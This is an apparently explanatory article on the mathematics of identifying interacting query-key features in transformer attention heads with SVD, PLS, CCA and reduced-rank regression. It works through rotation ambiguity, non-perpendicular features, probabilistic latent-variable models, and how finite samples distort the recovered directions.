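# When cross-covariance methods identify interacting features in neural networks, and when they cannot

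## Interacting features and what it means to identify them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, at the level of their weights and internal activations. Much of the work concerns features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions or small subspaces of its activations. For example, a feature might be that a word is a first name, or that it follows a title such as "Aunt". Two features interact when a step of the computation depends on both together. The standard example is the attention head, the component of a transformer language model that carries information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. How much it carries depends on a feature of the receiving token together with a feature of the sending token.

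Several methods search for interacting features by decomposing a matrix whose rows correspond to one token and whose columns correspond to the other. Some methods compute this matrix from an attention head's weights, and others use covariances measured over many prompts. Every matrix has such a decomposition, so these methods always return pairs of directions, even when the network does not use them. The directions may be one of many sets that fit equally well, or an artefact of the coordinates or the sample.

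This problem matters outside research because people want to cite the findings as evidence about a model, for instance in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) traces how an explanation of a model's internal workings ends up in a regulatory statement, and concludes that such evidence does not hold up when the analysis is changed in defensible ways. If another analyst can rotate the reported directions and fit the same data just as well, the filing reflects the choice of software as much as the model.

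### From two tokens to one score

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the algebra on which later work builds. A transformer holds a vector for each token, the token's activation, with d entries: hundreds in a small model, sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Write x for the activation of the token that receives information and y for the activation of a token that might supply it. The head multiplies each by a learned matrix, which gives a query and a key:

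q = W_Q x,  k = W_K y

Both are much shorter than the activations, often 64 or 128 entries. Call this number d_head. The attention logit is their scaled dot product:

ℓ = qᵀk / √d_head

The head computes one logit for each candidate token. A softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives weights that sum to one. A token with a large weight contributes more to the head's output, and researchers say that the head attends to it.

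Putting the definitions of q and k into the logit gives

ℓ = xᵀΩy / √d_head,  where Ω = W_QᵀW_K.

The query-key matrix Ω gives the score directly from the two activations, without explicit queries or keys. Ω is d × d, but its rank is at most d_head.

An expression of the form xᵀMy is a bilinear form: it is linear in x when y stays fixed, and linear in y when x stays fixed. This is what makes talk of interacting pairs exact. Suppose that x is a sum of feature directions fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and y a sum of feature directions gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Multiplying out,

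ℓ = (1/√d_head) Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀΩgⱼ).

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the number fᵢᵀΩgⱼ is the strength of their interaction.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) computed such terms for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after Mary" features on the key side. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle on the query side interacted with features for the same concept on the key side. The cross terms between these two interactions were weak, so the heads' scores had at least two independent parts.

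The formula is slightly more complicated in real models. Many rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on token position, so Ω changes with the distance between the tokens. Some rescale the activations before they enter the attention head. Each attention weight also depends on the logits for all the candidate tokens, because the softmax normalizes across them.

### Cross-covariance and its decomposition

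Now take the other kind of matrix, the one that comes from data. Sample many pairs of tokens, record q and k for each pair, and compute the covariance between every query coordinate and every key coordinate. The result is the cross-covariance matrix

C = E[(q − q̄)(k − k̄)ᵀ],

where E is the average over pairs and the bars mark means. For a toy head with d_head = 2, let C have the rows (6, −4) and (8, 3). The 8, for instance, is the covariance between the second query coordinate and the first key coordinate.

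The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of paired directions:

C = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

The u's are perpendicular unit vectors on the query side, the v's are perpendicular unit vectors on the key side, and the singular values σ are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. For the toy matrix,

- σ₁ = 10, with u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₁ = (1, 0);
- σ₂ = 5, with u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and v₂ = (0, 1).

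The σ₁ term has rows (6, 0) and (8, 0), the σ₂ term has rows (0, −4) and (0, 3), and the two terms add up to C. No other pair of unit directions, one in query space and one in key space, gives projections with a covariance above 10. The rank of the matrix is the number of non-zero singular values, which is two here.

The vectors (u₁, v₁) are not necessarily a pair of interacting features, and σ₁ does not necessarily measure the pair's importance. One form of partial least squares is this same singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix. Canonical correlation analysis and reduced-rank regression rescale one or both sides before decomposing.

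### Weights, data, and data under a contrast

A researcher who sets out to "decompose the query-key interaction" may have any of three matrices in mind, and they need not agree.

Ω depends only on the weights. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies when Ω's singular vectors coincide with the features that a head responds to. A large singular value of Ω means that the head would respond strongly to a particular pair of directions, but activations may never point in those directions.

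C depends on the prompts and on which token pairs the researcher samples from them. It can have a large entry for two coordinates that the head doesn't multiply together. Suppose that the first query coordinate covaries with the second key coordinate, because two topics tend to appear in the same texts, and that nothing else covaries. The SVD of C will rank this pair first, but the dot product, q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, has no term that multiplies q₁ by k₂.

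The contrastive covariance ΔC is an attempt to aim the data at one feature. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, define it as

ΔC = E[qkᵀ | the feature matches] − E[qkᵀ | it does not],

with other features held constant across the two conditions. For a head that picks out the fruits in a list, the matching keys come from fruit tokens and the others from tokens for animals or vehicles. The averages are not centred on their means, so "covariance" is a loose word for them, as Lee and colleagues note. The definition of the feature comes from the researcher, who must know what to look for before starting.

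### Four questions that often pass for one

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes its value. Different values must then produce different distributions, so someone with unlimited data could tell them apart. Values that differ only trivially count as the same. For example, flipping the signs of u₁ and v₁ together leaves σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case through equivalence classes, where the evidence determines a class of explanations but does not favour any member of it over another.

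In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of how a network computed a simple logical function. They found several sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single sub-network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports alternative groups of neurons in pre-trained language models too. These alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

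For interacting features, "did the method identify them?" runs together four questions.

Even with unlimited data, the pairs of interacting directions are not unique when two singular values are equal, a problem called rotation ambiguity. For example, raising the smaller singular value of the toy matrix from 5 to 10 makes it equal to the larger one and changes the matrix's rows to (6, −8) and (8, 6). The original pairs of directions still reproduce this matrix, but so does pairing (0, 1) with (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) with (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 10. Infinitely many other sets of pairs also reproduce it, and knowing the matrix exactly gives no basis for choosing among them.

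When the singular values are unequal, the SVD gives a unique answer, but that answer can still be wrong because the SVD always returns perpendicular directions and a network's features may not be perpendicular. For example, the original toy matrix is also the sum of two other pairs, one with query direction (1, 0) and key direction (6, −4), and the other with query direction (0, 1) and key direction (8, 3). These key directions are about 54 degrees apart, so the SVD would not return them even if they were the true features.

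Even a unique decomposition can be unstable in a finite sample. If the singular values are 10 and 9.9, the decomposition is unique in principle, but a sampling error about as large as the gap between them can rotate the estimated directions by tens of degrees. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this estimation error from non-identifiability. A larger sample reduces estimation error, but it doesn't make the directions identifiable when the singular values are equal.

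Cross-covariance can identify different features in the same attention head depending on the coordinates used. Doubling the first query coordinate and halving the first key coordinate leaves every dot product unchanged, so the head behaves exactly as before. More generally, *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that any invertible change to the queries preserves the attention scores if the keys undergo the matching inverse change. But the cross-covariance does change. In the toy case, its rows become (6, −8) and (4, 3), and its top pair of directions becomes (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8). Translated back into the old coordinates, the query direction now uses only the first coordinate, whereas before it combined both.

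This problem doesn't affect Ω, because the change and its inverse cancel in the product W_QᵀW_K. Position-dependent rotations also limit which changes are allowed. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), the remaining changes are a rotation and a rescaling within each of a set of two-dimensional planes.

Testing whether the network causally uses the directions requires changing the activations along them and measuring the effect on the attention or the output. Kamath and colleagues did this with a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name of an aunt named Sally. When they scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side, the model stopped producing "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, and they suspect this is because later heads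 compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

A successful intervention can still have more than one possible explanation. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification". None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required, and five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and a single coder read them, so the audit shows that the practice exists in prominent work but not how common it is.

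### The ladder from rank to causal use

Answers to these questions come in degrees. A method can establish a good deal about an interaction without recovering a single feature.

| Rung | What the analysis establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rank only | How many independent pairs of directions take part | Where the directions lie |
| Subspace | The span of the query directions and the span of the key directions | Which directions inside each span are the features |
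| Individual directions | Each direction, up to sign, scale and order | Whether the network uses them |
| Causally used directions | Directions whose alteration changes the attention or the output as predicted | Whether other routes could produce the same effect |

From the tied matrix with singular values 10 and 10, we can identify only the subspace, not the individual directions within it. This is uninformative in a two-dimensional toy example, where the subspace is the whole space, but in a head with 64 dimensions, finding the one plane in which an interaction takes place would be a substantial result.

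How precisely features must be identified depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues propose that steering a model's behaviour may need only the subspace that holds a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the individual elements. The statement "this direction encodes the user's identity" implies that at least individual directions have been identified, and a regulator would probably read it as a causal claim as well.

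The top rung, use, differs in kind from the others because only an intervention can show it. Better statistics can take an analysis from rank to subspace, and extra assumptions can take it from there to directions. Researchers can intervene before they know the directions. Lee and colleagues swapped the parts of two keys that lay in a recovered subspace, and attention moved from one token towards the other. This is causal evidence about the subspace as a whole, but it doesn't help determine the directions inside it.

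## What CCA, PLS and reduced-rank regression determine with unlimited data

With unlimited token pairs, a researcher would know every variance and covariance of the queries and keys exactly, but these would still leave some facts about the interacting features undetermined. Which facts depends partly on the method and partly on what the researcher assumes about the features.

### One decomposition with different whitening

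Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the oldest of the methods, in 1936 (Karakasis and Saad, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, 2026). CCA finds a direction u in query space and a direction v in key space that maximize the correlation between the projections uᵀq and vᵀk. It then finds further pairs in the same way, requiring their projections to be uncorrelated with those of earlier pairs. Partial least squares (PLS), in the SVD form introduced earlier, maximizes covariance instead, with u and v held to unit length. Reduced-rank regression (RRR) predicts k from q through a matrix of limited rank, chosen to minimize the squared error.

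CCA, PLS and reduced-rank regression each reduce to an SVD of C, and they differ only in what they whiten first. S_q and S_k are the covariance matrices of the queries and keys. Multiplying q by S_q^(−1/2) whitens it, making its coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance one.

| Method | Matrix it decomposes | Meaning of a singular value | Linear changes that leave the projections the same, up to overall scale |
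|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | C | Covariance of the two projections | Rotations and uniform rescalings of q or k |
| RRR, with q predicting k | S_q^(−1/2) C | Standard deviation of the part of k that the pair predicts | Any invertible change of q; rotations and uniform rescalings of k |
| CCA | S_q^(−1/2) C S_k^(−1/2) | Correlation of the two projections | Any invertible change of q or k |

Beaton (2020), in *Generalized eigen, singular value, and partial least squares decompositions*, builds a software package on the relationship between these methods. One routine takes two data sets and a constraint matrix for each. It performs PLS when the constraints are identity matrices and CCA when they are inverse covariance matrices.

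An example shows how much the methods can disagree. Suppose an attention head has three query coordinates and three key coordinates, and each query coordinate covaries only with the key coordinate with the same number. The query coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, as are the key coordinates.

| Coordinate | Standard deviation in q | Standard deviation in k | Correlation | PLS singular value | RRR singular value | CCA singular value |
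|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

PLS ranks the first coordinate highest, CCA the third, and RRR the second when it predicts k from q. When RRR predicts q from k, it ranks the first coordinate highest. A head's dot product is symmetric in queries and keys, so the head provides no basis for choosing which side should be the predictor.

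*Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025), a tutorial on signals between brain regions, shows when these methods give the same answer. RRR and CCA agree if the outputs are already white. RRR agrees with a plain SVD of the regression weights if the inputs vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, RRR can favor an input with smaller weights because that input has more variance. In one of the paper's examples, the first input's weights are twice as large as the second's, but the second input has nine times the variance. An SVD of the weights keeps the first input, while RRR keeps the second because it accounts for more of the output's variance (9 × 1² against 1 × 2²).

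The main attraction of CCA is that its projections don't depend on the choice of coordinates (last column of the first table). Whitening undoes any invertible change of coordinates except for a rotation, which the SVD then absorbs. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) uses CCA to compare layers of different networks for this reason, as the neurons of two networks have no natural correspondence. In an attention head, doubling the first query coordinate and halving the first key coordinate changes the top PLS pair, as in the earlier toy matrix, but not the CCA projections.

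CCA ignores scale, so its top pair can be almost perfectly correlated and still account for a negligible part of the variation in q and k.

In practice, many analyses called CCA don't have this invariance. Some first use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which a single set of variables varies most, and discard the rest. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that this truncation can change which subspace is kept, so the result is no longer invariant to every invertible map. Others add a small multiple of the identity to each covariance matrix before inverting it, as *Two-Manifold Problems* (2011) does. This stabilises the inversion but removes the invariance, because the added term doesn't transform along with the data. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), a suitably normalised similarity score based on this kind of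 CCA interpolates between the plain CCA score, a regression score, and a score that weights directions by their variance. A report that names only "CCA" therefore omits a choice that can affect the directions found.

### Many factorisations of one matrix

Suppose now that C really is a sum of interacting pairs,

C = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + … + a_r b_rᵀ = ABᵀ,

where the columns of A are the query features and the columns of B are the key features. Take any invertible r × r matrix R, and write R⁻ᵀ for the transpose of its inverse. Replace A by AR and B by BR⁻ᵀ. Then

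(AR)(BR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = A R R⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ = C.

The new features are mixtures of the old ones, and they reproduce the cross-covariance exactly.

These are also the only alternatives with r pairs, provided that A and B each have linearly independent columns. Since C has rank r, any other factorisation C = ÃB̃ᵀ with r pairs must have an Ã with the same column space as A. So Ã = AR for some invertible R, and cancelling A from both sides of ARB̃ᵀ = ABᵀ gives B̃ = BR⁻ᵀ. C therefore determines the span of the query features and the span of the key features, but nothing finer. The matrix R has r² free entries, of which r only lengthen one member of a pair and shorten the other. The remaining r² − r mix different pairs, which gives 90 free parameters for ten interacting pairs.

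Some of this freedom comes from how people state the methods. *SCoCCA* (2026), a method for breaking the representations of multimodal models into concepts, writes CCA for several directions at once as choosing U and V to maximise the trace of UᵀCV, subject to UᵀS_qU = I and VᵀS_kV = I. Replacing U by UR and V by VR, for any rotation R, changes neither the trace nor the constraints, so this criterion determines only a pair of subspaces, even when all the correlations differ. Determining the individual directions requires a further rule that the first pair alone must have the highest possible correlation, then the second, and so on.

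The same goes for RRR, whose squared error depends only on the product of its two factors. Wu and Pillow give two sensible ways to choose the factors. One takes the output directions from the principal components of the predicted outputs, and the other from an SVD of the fitted weight matrix. The fitted matrix is the same either way, but the two sets of directions generally differ unless the inputs vary equally in all directions.

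Requiring perpendicular directions removes nearly all of the freedom. Let C = UDVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, those of V are too, and D is diagonal with positive entries that all differ. Then

CCᵀ = UD²Uᵀ.

The uᵢ are eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix CCᵀ, and each eigenvalue that occurs once has only one unit eigenvector, up to sign. C therefore determines each such uᵢ up to sign. It also determines the matching vᵢ, which equals Cᵀuᵢ divided by the singular value, so flipping the sign of uᵢ flips the sign of vᵢ.

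Equal singular values bring back the rotation ambiguity. If several singular values equal σ, their joint contribution to C is σUVᵀ, where U and V contain only the tied directions. This equals σ(UR)(VR)ᵀ for any rotation R, but the query and key sides must use the same R.

A tie in one method may not be a tie in another. If q and k are both noiseless linear functions of the same few hidden strengths, every canonical correlation is exactly one, so CCA determines the directions only up to rotation. The covariances may still differ widely, and PLS may then return a unique answer.

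### Two features at an angle

Uniqueness is worth little if the unique answer is wrong. Let a head respond to two features whose directions, the same in query space and key space, are

a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Both are unit vectors, about 53 degrees apart. Give them equal weight, so that C = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ, which has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its singular values are 1.6 and 0.4. They are well separated, so the decomposition is unique up to sign. The singular vectors are proportional to

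(2, 1) and (1, −2).

The sum a₁ + a₂ is (1.6, 0.8), which points along (2, 1), and the difference a₁ − a₂ is (0.4, −0.8), which points along (1, −2). Neither direction is a feature. If a₁ stood for "this is a first name" and a₂ for "this follows a title", the sum would stand for a first name that follows a title, and the difference for a first name that doesn't. People are good at finding a meaning for such mixtures, which makes the error hard to notice.

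The angle of 53 degrees is not to blame. For any two unit vectors with a₁ᵀa₂ = c,

C(a₁ + a₂) = (1 + c)(a₁ + a₂) and C(a₁ − a₂) = (1 − c)(a₁ − a₂),

so equally weighted features always give their sum and difference. At 89 degrees the singular values are 1.017 and 0.983, and both returned directions are about 45 degrees away from both features. At exactly 90 degrees the singular values tie, and the features become one valid answer among infinitely many. There is no angle at which the SVD singles them out.

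Unequal weights bring the top singular vector closer to the stronger feature. If a₁ has ten times the weight of a₂, that vector is within 3 degrees of a₁. But the second singular vector must be perpendicular to the first, so it is about 40 degrees from a₂.

Whether whitening recovers the features depends on the rest of the variation in the queries and keys, which C doesn't include. Suppose first that the queries and the keys each have covariance C plus the same amount of noise in every direction. Then their covariances, S_q and S_k, have the same eigenvectors as C, and PLS, RRR and CCA all return (2, 1) and (1, −2).

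Now suppose instead that the queries consist only of the two features, with uncorrelated strengths, and that the keys do too. On each side, the strength of a₁ has variance 1.25 and that of a₂ has variance 2. For each feature, the covariance between query strength and key strength is still 1. The matrix C is unchanged, so PLS returns the same mixtures. But the correlations are now 0.8 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. CCA is invariant to invertible changes of coordinates, so it gives the same result as it would on the strengths themselves, and it recovers both features. RRR's result is between those of PLS and CCA, with a top key direction about 18 degrees from a₁.

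CCA returns the direction u that measures the strength of a₁. It is proportional to (1, −0.75), because q₁ − 0.75q₂ cancels the contribution of a₂. The feature itself lies along (1, 0), 37 degrees away. Multiplying u by the covariance matrix S_q gives the feature's direction, which statisticians call a loading. Reporting u as the feature direction is an error that remains even with unlimited data.

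Isolating individual features this way also requires that their strengths be uncorrelated within each token, that the correlations across tokens differ, and that no other variation mix the features. There must be no more features than dimensions, because otherwise linear projections cannot isolate each strength. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), and features such as "first name" and "follows a title" occur together, so their strengths are correlated within a token.

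### Models with hidden variables

A large canonical correlation means only that some combination of the first set of variables correlates strongly with some combination of the second. Karakasis and Saad argue that concluding more requires a model of how the data arose and conditions under which the method recovers the model's common factor. They describe work by Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos on two mobile-phone base stations that both faintly receive the same users at the edge of their cells. CCA recovers the subspace of those users' signals however strong the interference from nearby users, but separating one user's signal from another's requires more than CCA.

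Bach and Jordan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, supplied the standard model. In the notation used here, and leaving out the means,

q = Az + e,  k = Bz + f.

The hidden vector z has d independent standard normal entries, and A and B are the loadings. The noise terms e and f are normal, independent of z and of each other, and each may have any covariance matrix whatever. The model implies that C = ABᵀ, so the freedom to mix columns is built in. Their theorem describes exactly how much of it survives when the researcher fits the model by maximum likelihood. The best-fitting loadings are

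A = S_q U M₁,  B = S_k V M₂,

where U and V hold the first d canonical directions, and M₁ and M₂ are any d × d matrices such that M₁M₂ᵀ = P, the diagonal matrix of canonical correlations. The only other condition is that neither matrix may lengthen a vector, since otherwise the noise would need a negative variance somewhere.

The best-fitting model is not unique, even with a single hidden variable. If the canonical correlation is 0.64, the hidden variable could account for 64 per cent of the variance of both projections, or for 49 per cent on the query side and 84 per cent on the key side. Both models imply the same distribution of q and k. With more hidden variables, M₁ and M₂ can also mix them.

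Bach and Jordan assume that the canonical correlations all differ, so the canonical directions in U and V are unique up to sign. The loadings are still not unique, because the model doesn't require its factors to line up with those directions. The earlier fix also fails here, because it required the leftover variation in one feature's strength to be uncorrelated with the other's, and the noise in this model can have any correlations. Only the subspaces onto which the model projects q and k are the same in every solution.

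The leftover freedom is a rotation R only if we choose the solutions that leave as much variation as possible to the noise, which have M₁ = M₂ = P^(1/2)R. Later papers often call it a rotation, which assumes this choice. Without the choice, the freedom is larger, and *Beyond CCA* (Podosinnikova, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2016) describes it as any invertible matrix. The paper notes that this freedom affects the interpretation of the model's factors but not its predictions, and addresses it by using hidden variables that are not normally distributed.

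el Bouhaddani, Uh and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic partial least squares model*, wanted loadings that researchers could compare across medical studies, so they added enough assumptions to make them unique. Their model has two hidden vectors with r entries each:

q = At + e,  k = Bu + f,  u = Dt + h.

Under the assumptions listed below, the theorem shows that if two sets of parameters give the same covariance matrix for (q, k), their loadings agree up to the sign of each pair of columns, and all their other parameters are equal.

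| Assumption | Its part in the proof | What it would mean for an attention head |
|---|---|---|
| The columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are those of B | Turns the formula for C into an SVD | No two query features overlap, and no two key features do |
| The entries of t are uncorrelated, and D is diagonal with positive entries | Pairs each column of A with one column of B | Features vary separately, and each query feature has one partner among the keys |
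| The covariances of the pairs all differ, in decreasing order | Excludes rotations and fixes the order | No two interactions are equally strong |
| The noise terms e, f and h are independent, each with equal variance in all directions | Separates signal variance from noise variance | Apart from the features, queries vary equally in every direction, and so do keys |
| All variables are normal with mean zero | Makes the covariance matrix a full description of the data | Activations follow a bell curve in every direction |
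| The number r is known, and smaller than the dimension of q and of k | Leaves a direction that contains only noise | The researcher knows how many features there are, and they don't fill the head |

To prove this, let T be the diagonal matrix of the variances of t. The model implies C = A(TD)Bᵀ, which is an SVD with distinct singular values, so C determines TD, and determines A and B up to sign. On the query side, S_q = ATAᵀ + σ²I, where σ² is the noise variance. Some direction is perpendicular to every column of A, and the variance of q in that direction is σ². Subtracting σ²I from S_q leaves ATAᵀ, which gives T because A is known, and T and TD together give D. The same steps on the key side give the remaining noise variances.

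El Bouhaddani and colleagues fitted the model separately to measurements of sugar molecules on antibodies from two Croatian cohorts, of 951 and 796 people, and obtained almost identical loadings. This is good evidence that the loadings are stable, but no evidence that the true factors are perpendicular. Two large samples from the head whose features are 53 degrees apart would also give almost identical results, close to the perpendicular directions (2, 1) and (1, −2).

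Etievant and Viallon (2020), in *On some limitations of probabilistic models for dimension-reduction*, found a different weakness, which comes from the formula S_q = ATAᵀ + σ²I. This formula makes the columns of A the leading principal components of the queries, and the same holds for B and the keys. The model can therefore describe a relationship between q and k only where the directions in which they covary most are also the directions in which each varies most by itself. If the variances along these directions differ, a researcher could find every query feature from the queries alone.

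They tested the consequences on simulated data with 20 variables on each side, three hidden pairs and between 50 and 5,000 observations. When the data followed the probabilistic model, its fitting algorithm did well, but so did two separate principal component analyses. When the noise was no longer equal in all directions, plain PLS, which is a direct SVD of the cross-covariance, still came close to the true directions. The fitting algorithm did much worse than PLS and not much better than the separate analyses, and its answers tended to lie closer to theirs.

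Etievant and Viallon repair the model by using one hidden vector for both sides and letting the noise have any covariance matrix. They keep the perpendicular loadings and distinct variances, so C = ATBᵀ is again an SVD and the loadings are again unique up to sign. This removes their objection, and the theorem is correct, but the repaired model still gives the wrong features in the two-feature example. If the example's plane lies inside a 64-dimensional head that contains the features and equal noise in every direction, the model fits the covariances exactly, with loadings along (2, 1) and (1, −2). Because every matrix has an SVD, C alone can't be used to detect that the assumption of perpendicular features has failed.

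The newest result in this line tries to do without some of these restrictions. Arai (2025), in *Identifiability and improper solutions in the probabilistic partial least squares regression*, treats q as a set of predictors and k as the responses. Some hidden variables affect both sides, others affect only the predictors, and every observed coordinate has its own noise variance. Without further conditions, the shared hidden variables can rotate among themselves, and so can the unshared ones. Arai proves that the loadings are unique under these conditions:

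- the hidden variables account for the same fraction h² of the variance of every observed coordinate;
- there are fewer hidden variables than observed coordinates in total, no more shared ones than responses, and no more unshared ones than predictors;
- the columns of loadings from the shared variables to the responses are perpendicular, with distinct lengths in decreasing order, and so are those from the unshared variables to the predictors, all after rescaling each coordinate to unit variance;
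- the entries of each of these columns have a non-negative sum, which settles the signs.

The result depends heavily on the first condition. Once each coordinate has unit variance, the covariance matrix is the loadings' contribution plus (1 − h²) times the identity. The hidden variables are too few for their contribution to have full rank, so the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is 1 − h², which determines the noise covariance. The condition is restrictive for an attention head, where some coordinates may carry far more of the relevant signal than others, and rotating the coordinates will usually break it.

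Arai also criticises the model of el Bouhaddani and colleagues for its restrictions on the data. In a test that predicted resistance to three HIV drugs from mutations at seven positions in a viral protein, these restrictions reduced predictive accuracy slightly. For saquinavir, Arai's model explained 62 per cent of the variance in held-out data, the same as ordinary PLS regression, while the earlier model explained 58 per cent. For the other two drugs, Arai's model and the earlier one differed by less than one percentage point.

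The recovered hidden variables may not be the right ones, even though the fit is better and the solution is unique. For any set of shared loadings, an analyst can rotate the hidden variables until the response columns are perpendicular, without changing the distribution of the data. Requiring perpendicular columns therefore excludes no data set. It only selects one solution from each set of equivalent solutions, and a different rule would select different features.

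## How finite samples distort the recovered directions

Researchers estimate C from a finite sample, so they decompose C + E, where E is the sampling error. The SVD of C + E can return directions that are a few degrees from the correct ones or unrelated to them. How far off they are depends on the size of E, the gaps between the singular values of C, and the number of dimensions the method searches.

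### Small gaps and large rotations

Take a matrix with 1 and 0.98 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its leading direction is (1, 0) on both sides. Now let sampling error add 0.02 to both off-diagonal entries. The leading direction turns by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = (2 × 0.02) / (1 − 0.98) = 2,

which makes θ about 32 degrees. If the second diagonal entry is 0.5 instead of 0.98, the same error gives tan 2θ = 0.08, and the direction turns by only 2.3 degrees. The singular gap accounts for the difference. In the fragile matrix it is 0.02, no larger than the error itself. With an exact tie, even the tiniest error would decide the direction.

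Wedin proved a general bound in 1972. In the version that *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) presents, σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the true matrix, U and V hold its top r directions, and ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the error. If ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap σ_r − σ_(r+1), then on either side the distance between the true span of the top r directions and the estimated one is at most

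√2 · max(‖EᵀU‖, ‖EV‖) / (σ_r − σ_(r+1) − ‖E‖).

For small rotations this distance is nearly the angle in radians. In the example with 0.5, the bound is 0.059, or about 3.4 degrees. In the example with 0.98, the error equals the gap, so the theorem doesn't apply. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) quotes another version of the theorem, which measures the gap from the leading singular value of the sample matrix. That version applies to both examples and gives bounds of about 2.3 degrees for 0.5 and 38 degrees for 0.98.

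Since the theorem is about spans, it also shows how a subspace can be stable while the directions inside it are not. Suppose the singular values are 1, 0.98 and 0.3, and ‖E‖ is 0.02. The top direction may rotate by tens of degrees within the plane of the top two. But the gap between the second and third singular values is 0.68, so the plane can tilt by no more than about 2.5 degrees. An analyst with this sample can report the plane but not the two directions. Readers can check this only if the analyst publishes the singular values along with the vectors.

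The sampling error in a cross-covariance matrix is usually much larger than its individual entries suggest. Suppose a head has 128 query coordinates and 128 key coordinates, all with variance one and all unrelated, and a researcher collects 3,000 independent pairs. Each entry of the sample cross-covariance is then off by about 1/√3000, or 0.018. But the largest singular value of the error is about 0.42, according to a formula in Mergny and Zdeborová (2025), *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models*. It is so much larger because it measures the error along the pair of query and key directions where the 16,384 small errors add up the most.

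Wedin's bound covers the worst possible error of a given size. Sampling error doesn't tend to point in the worst direction, so random matrix theory can give sharper estimates.

### Perfect correlations in pure noise

CCA has a more severe failure, which follows from counting dimensions. In a sample of n query-key pairs, projecting the queries onto any direction in query space gives a list of n scores. These lists form a subspace of n-dimensional space, with as many dimensions as the queries have. The keys produce another subspace in the same way. Two centred lists correlate perfectly when one is a positive multiple of the other, so CCA finds a perfect correlation whenever the two subspaces share a line.

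Given 250 samples of two independent 128-dimensional vectors, CCA will report at least seven correlations of exactly 1. Centring makes each coordinate's 250 values sum to zero, which leaves 249 dimensions. Each vector's coordinates span a 128-dimensional subspace of these, and two such subspaces must share at least 128 + 128 − 249 = 7 dimensions. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, state the general rule and point out that the largest correlation is useless here because it equals 1 whether or not the vectors are related.

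Collecting more samples removes the perfect correlations but leaves very high ones. With 600 samples, the largest correlation between the same two independent vectors is still about 0.82.

### When CCA directions carry information

The figure of 0.82 comes from a formula in Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors*. They study samples in which the number of dimensions is a fixed fraction of the number of samples, and both grow. Write c_q for the number of query dimensions divided by n, and c_k for the same ratio on the key side. If queries and keys are independent, the square of the largest sample correlation approaches

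(√(c_q(1 − c_k)) + √(c_k(1 − c_q)))².

The square root of this is the noise ceiling. If there is a real correlation ρ, it produces a sample correlation above the ceiling only when

ρ² > √( c_q c_k / ((1 − c_q)(1 − c_k)) ).

In an attention head, both sides have the same number of dimensions, so c_q = c_k = c. The ceiling becomes 2√(c(1 − c)), and the smallest detectable correlation becomes √(c/(1 − c)). With 128 dimensions per side and 3,000 samples, c is 0.0427, the ceiling is 0.404, and the smallest detectable correlation is 0.211.

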